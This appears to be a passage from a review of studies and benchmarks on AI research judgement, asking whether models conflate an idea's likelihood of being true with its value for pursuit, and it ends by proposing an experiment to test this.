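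At least in the two studies that found a difference, people didn't treat "which do you believe?" and "which should we investigate?" as the same question. But this doesn't show that they avoid conflating the two judgements. The stories didn't vary what an investigation would require or achieve, so participants had no reason to investigate the less likely explanation except curiosity or a wish to rule it out. They were also choosing for imaginary experts and gave up nothing themselves.

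### What scientists want from a hypothesis

For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, extracted the puzzle each one addressed, removed the authors' own hypotheses, and had 26 AI systems propose new ones. Each author received five proposals based on their own paper. The 6,749 scientists who took part rated the proposals for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and how willing they would be to adopt them.

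Bao and colleagues compared ideas rated by the same scientist. Each extra point for probability went with an increase of 0.31 in willingness to adopt the idea, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. An idea rated one point less probable would therefore need about two and a half extra points for novelty to be equally attractive.

The study can't show that scientists conflate the two judgements, because they have good reasons to prefer ideas that are likely to work. Nobody rated how much a success would matter or what could be learned from a failure, and novelty is a poor substitute for either. Probability also counted for slightly more in biology and medicine than in social science, which Bao and colleagues attribute to the high cost of failed experiments in the life sciences. If they are right, some scientists were weighing costs when they seemed to be judging only truth.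 Each scientist also gave all four ratings together, so a halo effect, in which an overall impression of an idea influences every rating, could have strengthened all of these links.

Another of their results suggests that people can separate the two judgements. Senior scientists were less willing to adopt the AI's ideas, but didn't rate them as less novel, feasible or probable. They may have had good reasons for declining, such as full schedules, or may simply have disliked taking ideas from a machine.

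Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own, and rated them as more probable and feasible but less novel. Tests that use their ratings to assess a model's judgement should allow for this preference.

### Models that try to predict experts' ratings

Bao and colleagues then gave three models the scientists' rating instructions. The models' ratings correlated best with the scientists' on probability, but no correlation exceeded 0.35 on any dimension. Most of the models' scores fell just above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores barely helped. These were 2025 models, including DeepSeek R1 and a research version of OpenAI's o4-mini, so current ones may do better.

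Training helped more than instructions did. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on pairs of ideas that the same scientist had rated differently. On new pairs in biology, its choice matched the scientist's 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The best existing model of this kind scored between 49% and 55%. For comparison, when two reviewers at the same academic conference both judged a pair of papers, they agreed on the better one 61% of the time.

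Teaching the model to rate novelty, feasibility and probability together didn't make it worse at any of them. Bao and colleagues take this as evidence that the three are separable in experts' judgement. The result is encouraging, but a model could also learn all three easily if they mostly agreed. The three also leave out willingness to adopt, the rating closest to a judgement of whether an idea is worth pursuing. So the result shows that a language model can learn several distinct judgements about an idea, but not that it can separate whether the idea is likely to be true from whether it is worth pursuing.

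### Judging ideas by what happened later

Because expert ratings are opinions, an evaluator might prefer to check a model's judgements against later events. In *HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026), a model generated 200 research ideas about AI, half of them with the help of papers published before June 2023. A program then looked for similar papers among 27,589 published over the next 30 months. An idea scored well if the best matching paper had many citations or appeared at a leading conference, and it scored zero if nothing matched closely.

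A second model rated the ideas without being shown what came later. Among the 100 ideas based on earlier papers, its ratings for novelty and expected impact correlated negatively with the ideas' scores (−0.29 and −0.22), while its feasibility ratings correlated positively (+0.25). It gave 8 out of 10 to a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI agents, which matched no later paper. It gave 7.33 to a plan for making image generators more efficient, which closely resembled a paper that later received 53 citations. For the 100 ideas generated without earlier papers, none of the correlations was significant.

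Jiang concludes that language models overrate ideas that merely sound novel. That may be true of this judge, but the score is also higher for ideas that other people were about to have. If somebody publishes an idea within 30 months anyway, one more person working on it may add little. A good neglected idea, meanwhile, scores zero because nobody took it up. A judge that correctly took neglect into account could therefore do badly on this test.

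One of the judge's scores for novelty and feasibility rose with later success, and the other fell. If the judge had simply based both scores on one overall impression of each idea, they would have moved in the same direction. But Jiang didn't ask it how likely the ideas were to be true, or whether anyone should pursue them.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that four research communities published in 2026. The proposals matched the papers' ideas at only about 18% of the level at which the papers matched one another's. Because an idea can be right without resembling published work, the researchers also asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which was which. The AI proposals trailed the papers most on expected success. Those that resembled no human paper did worst, which suggests that most of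 them weren't good ideas that people had overlooked.

### Choosing between alignment proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the most relevant benchmark for alignment, tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers gave each an overall score from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one at least two points above the other.

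Other safety researchers would agree with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Nearly all the others were indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, a model has to be about ten points away from 50% to rule out luck, so even Fable 5's result is only just distinguishable from guessing.

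Some of the models' errors had little to do with research judgement. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question.

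The human answers are not very reliable either. Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. The 77% figure applies to the clearest cases, which are a sensible choice for a benchmark but less informative about ordinary disagreements.

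A low score on this benchmark isn't evidence that a model conflates the two judgements. The researchers gave each proposal one overall score, where 5 meant it was comparable to one from a full-time safety researcher. They could have marked a proposal down because its hypothesis seemed false, its method was weak or nobody would use the result, and a model might disagree with them about any of these.

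Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, tested only judgements about which idea is worth pursuing. They showed eight models the goals and results of a recent machine-learning paper and asked them to choose between two possible next steps, one from the paper's authors and one borrowed from a similar paper. Each model saw all 80 pairs in both orders. The models chose the authors' suggestion both times for 45% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% expected by chance. In a small pilot, ten people who saw each pair in only one order chose the authors' suggestion 61% of the time.

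Models also often preferred the borrowed suggestion in both orders. Trehan and Chopra don't treat that as a mistake, since the authors' choice might not be the best one. But they didn't ask the models whether either direction would succeed, so we can't tell whether the models chose the direction they thought was more likely to succeed.

### When the goal is easy to measure

Models look much better when they are given a clear goal. In *TasteVal*, a model decides which experiments to run on eight machine-learning problems, a separate AI agent runs them, and each solution is scored automatically. Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 human experts. The human attempts took about 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same results, although the plausible range was 1.15 to 4.37.

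Choosing an experiment is a small decision about what is worth pursuing. A model that used its budget only on the changes most likely to help a little would miss unlikely ones that could help a lot, so doing well probably requires considering how much each change could help. But here the score measures that, and the model quickly gets feedback on its choices. Someone has also already decided that the problem is worth the effort, which is the decision our researcher is asking about.

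Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar contrast in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. An assistant may therefore give good advice on how to test self-prediction but much worse advice on whether self-prediction is worth testing.

### Whether any of these studies isolates conflation

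The studies use words such as "taste" and "quality" to mean quite different things. The table lists what each study compared the models' answers with, and it also includes the soundness benchmark described earlier.

| Study | What people or models judged | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Whether a plan is sound | Reviewers' soundness scores |
| Mirabile and Lombrozo | Which hypothesis to believe and which to investigate | People's own ratings of each hypothesis |
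| Bao and colleagues | Novelty, feasibility, probability and willingness to adopt | Scientists' ratings |
| Jiang | Novelty, feasibility, impact and overall quality | Citations and venues of later papers |
| Zhong and colleagues | What to propose | Papers the field later published |
| Baig and colleagues | Which proposal is better | Safety researchers' overall scores |
| Trehan and Chopra | Which direction to take next | The original authors' choice |
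| *TasteVal* | Which experiment to run next | Progress on a measurable goal |

The studies by Mirabile and Lombrozo and by Bao and colleagues come closest to testing whether people conflate an idea's likely truth with whether it is worth pursuing, because each asked the same people for both judgements. But neither study varied what the work would achieve while holding the idea's chance of being right fixed. The other studies asked for only one of the two judgements, or for a mixture of them.

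### An experiment that would isolate it

An evaluator could start with the self-prediction proposal and write four versions that differ in only two sentences. One sentence would change the evidence. To make the idea more likely to be true, it would say that researchers have found that models carry accurate information about their own answers before giving them; to make it less likely, it would say that researchers have looked for such information and found hardly any. Neither finding tests the idea itself, so the proposed study could still produce new information.

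The other sentence would change the value of the work. In the high-value version, a company will use the training on its next model if the study succeeds and drop its plans for similar research if the study fails. In the low-value version, the company has already settled on another method, so neither result would change much. The company's plans are not evidence of whether the training works.

Suppose these sentences set p to 0.60 or 0.10, and set the study's payoffs to those of either the self-prediction idea or its less useful rival. The table shows the value of a six-week study and how often two imaginary assistants recommend it in 20 fresh conversations. All the numbers are invented.

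| Chance of being right | Value of the work | Result of the formula | Assistant that separates the judgements | Assistant that conflates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | High | 44.0 | 20 | 19 |
| 0.10 | High | 6.5 | 16 | 5 |
| 0.60 | Low | −0.8 | 7 | 17 |
| 0.10 | Low | −4.3 | 1 | 3 |

When the work is more valuable, the first assistant recommends the study 14 more times out of 20 on average, while the second assistant's count changes by only 2. When the idea is more likely to be right, the first recommends the study 5 more times and the second 14 more times. The middle two rows are the most informative because the idea more likely to be right is the worse use of six weeks.

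The evaluator would also need to ask the assistant how valuable a success and a failure would be. If the assistant rates a success as far more valuable in the high-value version but still recommends whichever idea is more likely to be true, it is conflating the two judgements. If it rates both versions as equally valuable, it has missed why the work matters. In that case, telling it to keep truth and pursuit apart wouldn't help much, but describing the value of each outcome more clearly might.

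One idea isn't enough, since the assistant might happen to know a lot about self-prediction. With 30 ideas, the evaluator could count how often the assistant prefers the unlikely, valuable version to the likely, unimportant one. Choosing at random would give a count of about 15. A count of 21 or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. A count of 9 or fewer would be just as rare, and would suggest that the assistant conflates the two judgements.

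The four versions have to differ enough in value for competent people to agree on which study is more worthwhile. The evaluator should check this before testing any model, given how poorly the safety researchers agreed at first. Alignment researchers could judge the same proposals, each seeing only one version of an idea so that they don't guess what the experiment is about. Their judgements would also provide a human baseline for these proposals, which Mirabile and Lombrozo's stories can't provide.

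The proposals shouldn't say whose ideas they are, or sycophancy could affect the results. The evaluator should also repeat the test when a model changes. Sunkavalli found that moving from one version of Claude Sonnet to the next lowered essay marks by an average of 133 points out of 1,000, so an old result may not apply to the model a researcher is using now.

### Asking for the two verdicts separately

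The same experiment could also test whether asking for each judgement in a separate session helps models keep the two apart. When Sunkavalli had six inexpensive models score each essay skill in a separate request instead of all at once, the typical leftover correlation between skills fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with a drop in five of the six models. This was a follow-up test on student essays, but it is a good reason to try separate sessions for research ideas.

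The evaluator could compare three arrangements:

1. The assistant gives both verdicts in one reply, with the truth question first half the time.
2. One session gives only the truth verdict, and a fresh session gives only the pursuit verdict.
3. One session gives the truth verdict, and a fresh session receives that number, but not the reasons for it, before giving the pursuit verdict.

If conflation were common when both questions were asked in one session but rare when they were asked in separate sessions, one answer would probably be influencing the other. If it were just as common in separate sessions, the assistant would be judging whether an idea is worth pursuing by how likely it is to be true, even when nobody had mentioned truth, and separating the sessions couldn't prevent that. Conflation could also be more common in separate sessions, because an assistant that has just given a 10%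 estimate may be more likely to treat "is it worth six weeks?" as a different question.

The second arrangement has a drawback. A pursuit verdict depends on the idea's chances, so the second session has to make its own estimate of them. It might assume 40% when the first session gave the researcher 10%, and the advice would then rest on a number the researcher never saw. The third arrangement avoids this. It also makes conflation easier to diagnose, because the session is given the probability, the cost and the payoffs. If it ignores the payoffs, a poor estimate of the idea's chances can't be the reason.

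With 30 ideas in four versions and five repeats of each, the experiment would take about 2,400 sessions, since the third arrangement can reuse the truth verdicts from the second. The repeats would measure how consistent a model is, but they can't make up for too few ideas. In Sunkavalli's study, averaging repeated marks made the models' scores more stable but not more accurate.

A researcher can run a small version of this test on a single idea. They can ask a model in one session how likely the idea is to be true, then open two new sessions and give each the same probability, plan and budget. In one, they say that a success would change what a company does, and in the other, that it would change nothing. If the model recommends the same work for the same reasons in both, the researcher should decide for themselves what a success would be worth before relying on the advice.
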